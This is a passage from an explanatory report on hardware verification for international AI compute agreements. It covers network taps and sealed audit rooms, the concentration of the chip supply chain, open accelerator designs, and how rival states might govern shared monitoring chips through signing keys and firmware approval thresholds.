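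Training is harder to monitor than inference. For inference, a tap could surround a few hundred accelerators, and most of the traffic that identifies the work would cross it as text. A training run may use an entire data center and constantly exchange intermediate numbers over much faster internal links. The verifier could put a single boundary around the whole cluster, or tap the internal links as well. Cankaya says engineers still have to find out whether splitters work reliably at those speeds.

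The sealed room, which might hold as few as three racks of equipment, would also have to recompute part of the training. A rack with 72 accelerators of the type used in a 100,000-chip cluster would need about 23 minutes to repeat one second of the cluster's work, even if the model fit in the rack's memory and the rack ran as efficiently as the cluster. Random samples would therefore have to be short, and the prover would have to save enough data to restart the training from the sampled points.

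False alarms could undermine the scheme politically. If the verifier checked 10,000 requests a day and technical faults caused one mismatch in every 100,000 checks, it would find an unexplained mismatch every ten days on average. If it treated each one as cheating, the treaty would soon collapse, but if it dismissed them all, the prover could pass off real violations as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors first and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. They would also need to limit the number of faults, because a malicious device could leak one bit with each deliberate fault.

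All of this depends on guarding the building. A hidden radio, or a signal sent through the power lines, could bypass the taps. Cankaya proposes monitoring everyone who enters, the cabling, the perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound emissions. Filters and jammers could weaken the remaining signals. Cankaya thinks keeping leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. At 1 kilobit per second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak.

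The sealed room needs much stricter protection because the verifier's computers inside it handle the prover's models and customer data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits there could matter. But the room is small enough to guard more closely than a whole data center.

### The Oxford proposal

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar system that relies on more mutual trust. The parties would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data center and send selected data, encrypted, to a neutral data center that they build and secure together.

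| | Cankaya's proposal | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring hardware | Each side relies on its own chips and checks the other's outputs | Both sides inspect the hardware or manufacture it together |
| Where the checks happen | A sealed room at each prover's site | A neutral, jointly secured data center |
| Main security problem | Many rooms to guard | Sensitive data has to leave the prover's site |

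Harack and colleagues agree with Cankaya that the parties cannot fully verify a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. But a network monitor doesn't need the newest manufacturing process, so they suggest rivals could produce it together at an older factory. They think such hardware could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, while adding a feature to AI chips and deploying enough of them would take several years.

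They also describe a version that uses the confidential computing already built into AI hardware instead of new network devices. It would be quicker to introduce, but attacks such as TEE.fail have since made it much less convincing when the prover owns the building. The network version avoids that weakness, though Harack and colleagues say its cost and difficulty at scale are still unclear. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

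The choice between many sealed rooms and one neutral site is less settled than the table suggests. Cankaya prefers to keep even encrypted data on the prover's premises, but acknowledges that secrets could leak from each additional room. A company with two large data centers might accept a room in each, while a country with fifty might prefer one heavily guarded site and a secure way to transfer the data.

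### The first pilots

Cankaya and colleagues have not tested their gateway in hardware. Their Python simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, around 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have built a programmable switch that cleans headers at full speed, so the speed seems achievable. The new and untested part is the cross-checking between devices that each treat the others as untrusted. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly the pay of a small engineering team for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts.

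Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects under way in the second half of 2026. Amodo, an engineering company that also received a flexHEG grant, is building a recomputation pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical method for checking a model's outputs even when a second run gives slightly different numbers. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis, and ways to confirm that a machine's memory has been wiped.

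The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the verification methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because the developers can't choose only the attacks their system survives. Amodo's account includes no results from either project, so it doesn't show how often the taps miss traffic or how many honest jobs fail recomputation.

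A successful test on one rack would also leave much of Cankaya's proposal untested. It would avoid most of the problems of monitoring a large training run, and a domestic red team is a weaker adversary than a foreign government that controls the building.

### Where open designs still help

Published designs are still useful when the two sides avoid sharing a chip. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that transparent designs and supply chains could add another layer of protection, although their gateway does not depend on them. A prover would have good reason to study the verifier's tap before letting it read customer data, because checking the tap's output shows what leaves through the cable but not whether the box also contains a radio. The tap's design is a good candidate for publication because the tap can work with fixed circuits and no software. Both sides also need to know exactly how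 it groups packets so that they can calculate the same hashes.

The audit software has to be open to both parties because it determines what counts as a violation and processes the prover's most sensitive data. The parties could review the source code, build it independently, and have the small trusted computers run only programs that both sides have signed.

Open designs could also help each side build devices it trusts. A country with only an old chip factory could adapt published RTL for a simple controller instead of buying one abroad. But if every country copied the same design, one flaw could compromise all their computers at once. Cankaya therefore wants the devices to share as little code and hardware as possible. The parties could publish a common specification and test suite, and each country could write its own RTL.

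FlexHEG's defenders have good answers to Cankaya. The recommendation is for general-purpose processors and AI accelerators, not for a small guarantee processor made on an older process, which auditors could inspect much more thoroughly. A monitor beside the accelerator can also observe training that a tap at the edge of the cluster would miss. If its enclosure worked, the verifier might not need to watch the whole building around the clock. But nobody has yet shown that such an enclosure would withstand attack by a state, so both schemes may need guards.

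A mutually trusted chip matters most when the hardware has to enforce the rules. If a monitor only reports, the verifier can build it and the prover can check what it sends, as with the network tap. Cross-checking does not work as well for a device that can stop an accelerator. If the prover's chip and the verifier's chip must both agree before the accelerator stops, the prover can always refuse. If either chip can stop it, the verifier can shut down the prover's data center at any time.

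## Using open designs to reduce dependence on a few vendors

Two governments that each built their own monitors would probably still buy Nvidia accelerators made by TSMC. Open designs could reduce this dependence too, but only at some stages of production.

### How concentrated the supply chain is

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated a market is. Economists square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

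Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, a unit that compares each chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The index for accelerator design is based on these figures.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 4,298 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
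| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100% | 4,823 |

A score of about 4,800 is close to that of a market with two equal companies. The inputs are estimates, because chip companies rarely disclose exact sales. The research group Epoch AI warns that most figures in its *AI Chip Sales* database, which uses the same unit, could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. But even if Google had shipped 1.5 times as much as the table shows, the score would still be about 4,400.

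A company that wanted to own its chips had even less choice. At the end of 2025, Google and Amazon were making accelerators for their own data centers, and outsiders could only rent them. Excluding those two, Nvidia's share rises to 89% and the index to about 8,000. Google was due to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, which should bring the 8,000 figure down.

Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Its rivals are growing too, so this figure alone does not show whether its market share has changed.

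Fabrication is far more concentrated than design. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. If TSMC made every chip in the table except Huawei's, and one other company made Huawei's, the index for fabrication would be about 9,400.

Suppose a new accelerator with an open design took ten percentage points of market share from Nvidia. The design index would fall from about 4,800 to 3,700, a large improvement. But if TSMC also made the new chip, the fabrication index would stay at 9,400.

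The other layers have few suppliers as well, and an open design helps less the further down the chain one goes.

| Layer | Main suppliers | What an open design changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | New companies can start from published RTL | The cost of finishing and testing a product |
| Software | Nvidia, through CUDA | Programmers can study the hardware and write their own compilers | Years of existing CUDA code |
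| Design tools | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Open tools can handle older processes | Advanced processes still need commercial tools |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Designers can adapt the chip to use other memory | No new memory factories |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Engineers can adapt the RTL for a second foundry | A new layout for each foundry, and few foundries to choose from |
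| Packaging | TSMC and a few specialists | Open standards let chiplets from different companies fit together | Limited capacity for the most advanced packages |
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Nothing | The whole dependence |

(CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns onto wafers, and the most advanced processes need extreme ultraviolet light.)

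### What a published design would save

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. An open design would do little to lower the production cost. HBM generally costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the B200's roughly 190 GB would account for 30% to 60% of that cost. A rival would have to buy the same memory from the same three companies, and would probably pay more because it would order less.

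The savings would have to come from the other $24,000 or more, which pays for Nvidia's research, software and profit. A competitor would have to pay for its own design too, which would leave it less room to undercut Nvidia's price.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC in March 2024 that the company had spent about $10 billion on research and development for the Blackwell generation. Nvidia had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, so the development cost comes to about $3,300 per GPU. If a country spent the same amount developing a chip and made 50,000 for its own use, the development cost would be $200,000 per chip, excluding manufacturing.

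A widely quoted estimate from the consultancy International Business Strategies puts the cost of designing a 5 nm chip at about $540 million, including software and prototypes, though a less ambitious chip would cost much less. Spread over 50,000 chips, $540 million is $10,800 per chip, and over 5,000 chips it is $108,000. Small buyers therefore have the most to gain from sharing a design, which is probably the best economic argument for open accelerators.

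But free RTL removes only part of the cost of making a chip. Each company that wanted to manufacture the chip on an advanced process would still have to license memory and network interfaces, draw a layout, pay for masks and test the result. Several companies could share these costs too by pooling their orders for a single chip, but they would then all depend on the same product.

Tenstorrent, a Toronto company that designs AI chips around RISC-V, still depends on outside chip factories even after raising $2.2 billion. *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $6.2 billion in October 2026, less than two years after it had raised $693 million. Some of the new money will pay for manufacturing and sales, but *Tenstorrent raises $1.5bn to scale its alternative to Nvidia’s AI computing* (Move the Needle, 2026) notes that the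 company has announced no plan to build factories.

Newcomers also have to compete for capacity in those factories. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. If some of this is for advance orders of wafers and memory, a rival with a finished design may have to wait.

### RISC-V as a base

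An accelerator needs ordinary processor cores to direct its arithmetic units. Designers who base these cores on RISC-V can use operating systems and compilers that others have already adapted to it, which saves a small team years of work.

RISC-V also lets designers add their own instructions, and AI chips depend heavily on these. *Erbuim RISC-V Isotope*, the documentation for a small open AI chip called Erbium, lists standard RISC-V instructions for whole numbers and fractions, then custom ones for vectors and matrices. A compiler that supported only the standard instructions could produce programs that run on Erbium, but they would not use the vector and matrix circuits that make it an AI chip. Using the same code on two different RISC-V accelerators can therefore be as hard as using it on both Nvidia and AMD chips.

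European governments and companies have high hopes that RISC-V will reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. In January 2026 the OpenHW Foundation, a nonprofit that develops open processor designs, launched a collection of RISC-V components. *The OpenHW Foundation unveils the first industry-ready RISC-V ecosystem* (Loungou, 2026) describes it as Europe's first comprehensive collection of industry-ready RISC-V components. A shared library like this saves companies from repeatedly designing the same basic parts.

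Companies that use open designs still have to buy the harder parts. Openchip, a European company designing RISC-V systems for AI, licensed its on-chip network from Baya Systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Openchip taps Baya Systems data-movement platform for RISC-V systems* (2026). The network moves data between cores and chiplets, so Openchip will depend on a private supplier for an important part of its product.

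### Open accelerators beside Nvidia's Rubin

Gemmini, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley introduced in 2021, generates accelerator designs. An engineer chooses the number of multipliers and the amount of memory, and Gemmini produces the RTL. The multipliers sit in a grid and pass numbers to their neighbors, so the chip can use each number many times after reading it from memory once. Google's TPUs work on the same principle.

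Vortex, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is closer to an ordinary GPU. It runs the same instruction on many pieces of data at once and accepts programs written in OpenCL, an open alternative to CUDA. Its developers ran a 32-core version on an FPGA in 2021.

The newest open project, the CORE-ET Silicon Platform, began as a commercial product. Esperanto Technologies, founded in 2014, built a chip with more than 1,000 small RISC-V cores and closed in July 2025. The company said it closed because competitors had lured its engineers away with offers of up to four times their pay, according to *Esperanto lives on at AINekko* (2025). The startup Ainekko then acquired the designs. BriefGlance's *Ainekko’s Open Silicon Gambit* (2026) reported on June 2 that Ainekko had contributed a version of them, CORE-ET, to the OpenHW Foundation.

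The OpenHW Foundation describes CORE-ET as a platform for running AI models at low power in devices such as robots and drones. The published parts include the architecture, RTL, an emulator and development tools, under a permissive license that lets anyone change and sell the design. The foundation said that the whole design was on its way to manufacture on a 16 nm process. Erbium, the first test chip, has eight cores.

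As with Occamy, the published files are not enough to rebuild the original chip. Jon Peddie Research notes that Ainekko's release leaves out blocks that Esperanto had licensed from others, such as the PCIe controllers.

The project is also still small. The Eclipse Foundation's *CORE-ET Silicon Platform (ETSP)*, a page of activity statistics, lists 39 commits (recorded changes to the files) by five people between early May and late June 2026. That count excludes the years of work Esperanto did before the release. OpenTitan, a much simpler chip, has had more than 275 contributors. A company that built a product on CORE-ET would therefore have few outside engineers to help fix problems.

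The table compares these designs with Tenstorrent's current chip, Blackhole, and Nvidia's, Rubin.

| Chip or design | What is open | Process | Peak speed | Software | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemmini | RTL generator | 16 and 22 nm test chips | 0.5 trillion 8-bit operations/s (16 × 16 grid at 1 GHz) | Open research tools | Research |
| Vortex | RTL | FPGA | 0.026 trillion 32-bit operations/s | OpenCL | Research |
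| Occamy | RTL of the digital logic | 12 nm | 4.1 trillion 8-bit operations/s | Open research tools | Working research system |
| Erbium (CORE-ET) | RTL | 16 nm | 0.13 trillion 32-bit operations/s if it ran at 1 GHz | Open tools for AI inference | Test chip |
| Blackhole | Software, but not the chip's RTL | 6 nm | About 720 trillion 8-bit operations/s | Open source | On sale |
| Rubin | Very little | 3 nm | 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations/s | CUDA | Full production |

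(The Erbium figure assumes that each of its eight cores does eight multiplications and eight additions per clock tick.)

Nvidia's listed peak 8-bit speed for Rubin is about 4,300 times Occamy's. Much of the gap comes from size and manufacturing. Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies of around 800 square millimeters each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). A university could fill that much silicon with copies of its published Gemmini grid, but it would need a 3 nm factory, a network to connect the copies and enough memory bandwidth to keep them busy. Rubin's memory supplies 19.2 terabytes per second.

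### What Tenstorrent publishes

Blackhole is the only chip in the table that comes close to Rubin, but it is the least open of the alternatives. Tenstorrent's *The Open Hardware Revolution* describes an open-source software stack, a free standard for connecting chiplets, and "transparent" processor designs, which customers have to license. Customers can change the software and keep using it if Tenstorrent fails, but they need an agreement to take the RTL to another company.

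Tenstorrent (2026) sells a server called Galaxy with 32 Blackhole chips, starting at $110,000. It performs 23 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so each chip has about 1/24 the speed of Nvidia's Rubin GPU. Galaxy costs roughly $4,800 per 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, a Rubin GPU would cost about $84,000, including its share of the rack. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for racks of the previous Nvidia generation. Although a single Blackhole card launched at $999, according to TechPowerUp, Galaxy is cheaper by this measure only if Rubin costs over half as much again as the previous generation.

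Peak speed is a poor guide to how fast a chip generates text, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory for every word. The gap in memory speed is wider. Each Blackhole chip can read about 0.5 terabytes per second from its main memory, 1/38 of Rubin's rate. Tenstorrent makes up for some of this with fast memory on the chip itself. In its own benchmark, it reports that a group of Galaxy servers can produce more than 350 tokens per second for each user of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the company chose for the test.

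The main memory in Tenstorrent's Blackhole chip is GDDR6, the type used in gaming cards, instead of HBM. This makes Tenstorrent more independent because it doesn't have to compete with Nvidia for HBM. However, a company with a completely closed design could make the same architectural choice.

### Software and shared standards

Most AI developers care about whether their programs run and never look at an accelerator's RTL. Researchers have written those programs for Nvidia's CUDA for almost two decades, so a buyer who switches to another brand may have to rewrite code and deal with new bugs. Some programs will also run slowly until an expert tunes them.

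AI papers are naming some chips from Nvidia's competitors more often, which may be a sign that dependence on Nvidia is easing. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 from 137 to 213, though Nvidia remained far ahead. These counts are weak evidence of actual use. The title of Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), an audit of 4,000 popular models, suggests that many developers don't say what hardware they trained on.

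Open frameworks such as PyTorch make it easier to switch chip brands. A developer describes a model once, and each chipmaker supplies the software that translates the description for its own hardware. Tenstorrent says 90% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, work on its chips. The lack of support for the other 10% could be a serious problem for a company that uses one of those models.

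HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevétel* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which maintains widely used software that runs on several brands of chip. If the deal closes, rival chipmakers would have reason to worry about how well Hugging Face would support their products. They could copy the open-source code and maintain it themselves, but winning over the Hugging Face site's users would be harder.

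Standards for connecting chips address a different kind of lock-in. NVLink, Nvidia's interconnect, ties a rack to Nvidia's accelerators. In 2025, a group of companies including AMD, Google and Microsoft published the first version of an alternative, UALink, which can connect up to 1,024 accelerators from any maker that follows the specification. Tenstorrent connects its servers with ordinary Ethernet, for which many companies sell switches and cables. Its Open Chiplet Atlas standard, which had more than 50 partners at launch, aims to let chiplets from different suppliers work together in one package, so a company could buy a memory chiplet from one supplier and design only the AI chiplet itself.

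These standards can help most buyers more than open RTL can. A data-center operator has no use for a chip's source code, but can save money immediately if two brands of accelerator fit the same rack and run the same programs. But a standard does not guarantee that a second brand exists or performs well.

### Other ways to reduce dependence

Cloud companies' own chips have reduced Nvidia's share more than anything else. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. The TPU succeeded without published RTL. But Google relies on Broadcom to handle the TPU's physical design and place the orders with TSMC, so it has exchanged one powerful supplier for another, with better terms and more control. Google's cloud customers have gained a second option, though they can't move a program written specially for TPUs to another cloud.

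Only companies that need hundreds of thousands of chips can take this route. A mid-sized country or a university needs fewer, so it has to buy chips from a vendor or share a design.

Antitrust authorities can stop a dominant company from becoming more dominant. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia gave up the deal two months later. Regulators could examine the Hugging Face purchase in a similar way, or forbid contracts that punish customers for buying other brands. Such measures help companies that already have a competitive product, but they don't fund the development of new ones.

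Public procurement could help spread the cost of designing an open chip. Governments are now large buyers of accelerators, though they often buy from the market leader. Nvidia says it is working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a national AI system with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. If Japan had reserved a tenth of that computing power for open-design chips that performed like Blackhole, it would have needed about 67,000 of them. Spread over that many chips, a $540 million design cost would add about $8,000 to each. One order of this size would not make the chip competitive, but three or four governments ordering together might.

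A government can also reduce its dependence on a few vendors somewhat without choosing a new chip. It could require publicly funded software to run on at least two brands of accelerator, or require new data centers to use open network standards. Either rule would make it easier to invite competing bids for its next purchase.

### More suppliers and harder verification

Verification is easier when there are few suppliers. The five designers in the table account for nearly all high-end accelerators, so a rule binding them could put a monitor in almost every new chip. Four of the five are American, which is why the Chip Security Act could have a wide effect. Ansari argues that hardware-level governance is feasible only because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and that the period in which this holds is getting shorter.

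Open designs would weaken a monitoring mandate in two ways. First, every new accelerator would need its own connections to a monitor, and a small team of auditors could check these for five designs but might not manage fifty. Second, a permissive license, such as the one for CORE-ET, allows anyone to delete parts of the design. If the foundation added a monitor to the published RTL, a company could remove it before sending the layout to a factory.

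Supporters of open hardware can reasonably reply that open designs would add variety without removing the manufacturing bottleneck that makes verification practical. TSMC makes nearly all accelerators, no matter how many companies design them, so a verifier could count chips there. TSMC could also use circuit extraction to look for an approved monitor in an accelerator's layout, and refuse to manufacture the chip without one.

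The count seems feasible. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies of 800 square millimeters, and each Rubin GPU uses two, so a wafer yields at most about 30 GPUs. But some dies always have defects, and only the factory knows how many. If it reported that 60% of the dies worked when 70% did, one working die in seven would be missing from the count. Inspectors would also have to count the discarded dies or watch the factory destroy them.

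It would also be harder to tell which chips to count. TSMC knows what a Rubin is, but someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar design is an AI accelerator and how powerful it is. A company that wanted to avoid the rule could split its accelerator into small chiplets, order them under different names and have them assembled in another country. Chiplet standards would make this easier because they allow parts from different orders to work together.

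Accelerators could also be counted by tracking HBM, which almost every leading accelerator uses and only a few companies make. A chip like Blackhole could escape this check too, because it uses the same kind of memory as gaming cards instead of HBM. About 27,500 Blackhole chips have the same peak speed as 10,000 H100s, and their memory would be hard to pick out among the huge number of memory chips made for gaming cards.

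Older factories are less of a worry for now, because a cheater would need nearly five million chips like Occamy, which is made on a 12 nm process, to match 10,000 H100s.

The most serious gap in the reply already exists, because TSMC has not been allowed to make Huawei's recent designs. Huawei's chips account for about 3% of the shipments in the table, or 132,000 H100-equivalents in a single quarter. At peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order, in less than five days. A verifier who counted every wafer at TSMC would see 97% of the market but could still miss a very large training run.

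So the reply holds only while new suppliers design chips but don't manufacture them. If Tenstorrent and a dozen similar companies order their chips from TSMC, a verifier can still count them, though less conveniently. But the verifier would need each government's consent to count chips if governments also built their own advanced factories to escape dependence on TSMC. Open designs would give a new factory something to make, but they make little difference to how soon this happens, because building the factory is the hard part.

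A verifier can also count chips in the data centers where they are installed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could check these companies' data centers regardless of who made the chips. But the world total is 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the other 29% is still about 5 million, enough for 500 clusters of 10,000.

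Open network standards are a rare case where the same choice helps with both verification and reducing dependence on a few vendors. A network tap built for NVLink doesn't work on another company's links, and its builders may need Nvidia's help. One built for Ethernet could monitor clusters of Tenstorrent's chips and any others that use Ethernet. A government that required open links in its data centers would make it easier to change suppliers and easier for a rival's inspectors to install the same equipment in all of them.

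## Getting rival states to accept and govern a shared design

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. An open design could have settled part of that dispute. The rest was about who would control the chip after its sale, a question states would also have to settle for any monitor they shared.

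### China's questions about the H20

The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons. It pointed out that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, and that American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill about future exports, two months earlier. The bill gave China some reason to worry about future chips, but it was not evidence of what was inside the H20.

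Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either, and that adding one would give hackers a way to attack. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and later that month Nvidia asked suppliers to pause work on it.

In December 2025 President Trump said the US would allow sales of a faster chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Rules issued the following month require an independent laboratory to test the chips' performance before they go to China. The test reassures the US government about the chips' speed, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer worried about backdoors, because it gives Americans another chance to handle the chips before delivery.

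If Nvidia had published the H20's RTL and firmware, Chinese engineers could have searched them for a circuit or command that disabled the chip remotely. They would still have had to show that the silicon matched the files, which is very slow for a chip that large. Nvidia would also have kept the key that signs new firmware, so it could have added a kill switch later, perhaps because a court or government had ordered it to. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese accelerators, and publishing the code would not have changed that.

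### Who designs the monitor and watches the factory

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international body to maintain the flexHEG standard, oversee production and decide which chips need a monitor. The body could adapt an existing design or have rival states develop a new one together.

Publishing a design might not be enough to satisfy rival states. Many people suspect the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, of hiding weaknesses in two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore want engineers from rival states to justify each design choice to one another. They think existing RTL and firmware could pass such a review, because auditors can check digital logic after it is designed. Physical defenses are harder to check, so Aarne and Petrie expect the secure enclosure to need a new, joint design.

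If the states cannot work together, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Bloc A would have a strong incentive to make an enclosure that bloc B could not open. The same arrangement would not work for the guarantee processor, because bloc A could hide a flaw that let it restrict bloc B's chips. Instead, each device could hold one processor from each bloc and lock down if their outputs differed, though either bloc could then stop the device at will. Aarne and Petrie accept that this design might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

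Each bloc would keep at least one person at the factory at all times. The manufacturing equipment could block any other design unless the international body permitted it. Staff would send finished processors to randomly chosen testing facilities, then give each customer a random selection.

Inspectors would also thoroughly test about one in 1,000 finished devices and photograph some of those. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With ten altered devices, the chance would fall to 1%. Allocating devices at random would still stop the attacker from choosing whose data centers received the altered ones.

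### Who holds the keys

Each monitor should generate its own signing key and never release it, because a manufacturer that supplied the keys could keep copies and forge reports. Every party should record the matching public key.

A separate set of keys controls the firmware. Aarne and Petrie propose that the factory load each processor with the public keys of its "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, which would sign updates with their private keys. An employee who swapped a public key during assembly could give an approver's vote to someone else, so inspectors should read the keys back from finished devices.

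### How many states should sign an update

Aarne and Petrie start with a rule that every approver must sign every update. This protects each approver against hostile changes, but it also lets any one of them block an urgent repair. The alternative is to require signatures from only *k* of the *n* approvers.

The table assumes nine approving states with one vote each. It also assumes that each state has a 30% chance of supporting an abusive rule and a 90% chance of signing a security fix on time, and that the states decide independently.

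| Signatures needed | States needed to block an update | Chance an abusive rule passes | Chance a security fix passes on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9.9% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5% | 99.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.4% | 94.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.04% | 77.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.002% | 38.7% |

Each extra signature makes abuse harder and reduces by one the number of states that can block a fix. In general, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block an update. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few, because the remaining *k* states could still pass it.)

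Real states would not vote independently. Suppose the US has three close allies among the nine states, China has two, and the other two are neutral. With a threshold of six votes, the US bloc and the neutral states could impose a rule on China, perhaps one that slowed down Chinese chips. China would therefore insist on a threshold of seven. But then either China's bloc of three or the US bloc of four could block any security fix.

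The danger grows if firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie would give each version a limited life, such as three months, so owners would have to install the latest rules. If the approvers could not agree on the next version, every monitored accelerator would lock down when the current one expired. To prevent this, a smaller number of approvers could extend the current version's life. If an extension required five signatures, neither bloc could shut down the world's data centers by refusing to sign, since at least five states would remain. But an extension would also leave any security flaws in the old version unfixed.

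The parties could let five states approve security fixes and require seven to approve changes to the rules. Five states might then disguise a rule change as a fix, because an update to the firmware that enforces the rules can also disable them. A one-week wait between publishing the source code and installing it would give every state time to read the change, but would leave the flaw unpatched for that week.

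Some states might also agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centers. With thresholds of seven and five, at least three of the nine approvers would have to sign both versions. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and does not sign conflicting versions.

A state could also be slow to install a new version. In three months, 100,000 H100s running at peak speed could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 15 training runs at the threshold in the revoked US executive order. The approvers would want a deadline much shorter than three months for an important rule.

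### Older chips and how a party leaves

Even if every new accelerator had a monitor, states would still own millions without one. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on chipmakers' sales records and export registries, then inspect the chips at random and recall some for retrofitting. They think registration should cover even fairly weak data-center chips, because a registry costs little and the parties might want to regulate those chips later.

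No census of AI chips would be complete. Epoch AI estimates that there are 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and if 1% of them went missing, whoever held them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half days at peak speed. A government might move chips to a secret site and claim to have lost them in transit. If chips needed regular operating licenses, the authorities could refuse to renew the licenses of missing chips, but older chips have no such lock.

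How a state could leave depends on whether the monitors only report or also enforce rules. If they only report, the state stops sending reports and the others decide how to respond. If they also enforce rules, the state's chips remain restricted after it leaves, and it has to manufacture new ones to escape the restrictions, which gives the other parties time to react. The agreement should therefore specify whether a departing state receives a final update that unlocks its chips. An update would make leaving easy, but without one the state's data centers may stop working when the firmware expires, and few governments would join on those terms. As a compromise, Aarne and Petrie describe a permanent set of baseline rules that would still allow computing in small clusters.

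They think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, because when one side breaks it, the other can abandon it the same day. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly found a way around the monitors could race ahead while its rival's chips remained locked. It could then refuse to sign any update that closed the loophole.

Their argument that either kind of agreement could last rests on a simple model of two rivals. Suppose that keeping the present balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing or a global catastrophe is worth 0. If the side that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning, breaking it is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, before allowing for catastrophe. An 11% risk of catastrophe reduces this to about 1, so neither side gains by cheating. Aarne and Petrie put the risk needed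 to remove the incentive to cheat at about 10%.

The result depends heavily on how much each side values winning. If winning were worth 3, the risk of catastrophe would have to reach 56% to keep both sides in the agreement. A government that expects winning to bring permanent dominance and doubts that AI is dangerous would have little reason to stay.

### Sovereignty, surveillance and abuse

Many governments would dislike giving foreigners a vote over chips they own. A veto reassures the largest states, but not countries without one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share an approver's seat. They also argue that a vote could appeal to states that are falling behind in AI, because it would give them a lasting say over a technology that others would otherwise control.

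They reply to the charge of surveillance that a monitor would be used to answer only specific questions. The owner would always know what the monitor was proving and could refuse, and monitors would go only on specialized AI chips, never on phones or personal computers. This is technically convincing, but in practice a company would find it hard to refuse its own government, and a treaty partner would probably treat refusal as a violation.

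The registry is a more serious risk to secrecy, because a list of every large data center would help an enemy choose targets. A state could limit this risk by handing over a hash of each entry, with a secret random number added before hashing so that nobody could guess the contents. It would then reveal only the entries that inspectors picked.

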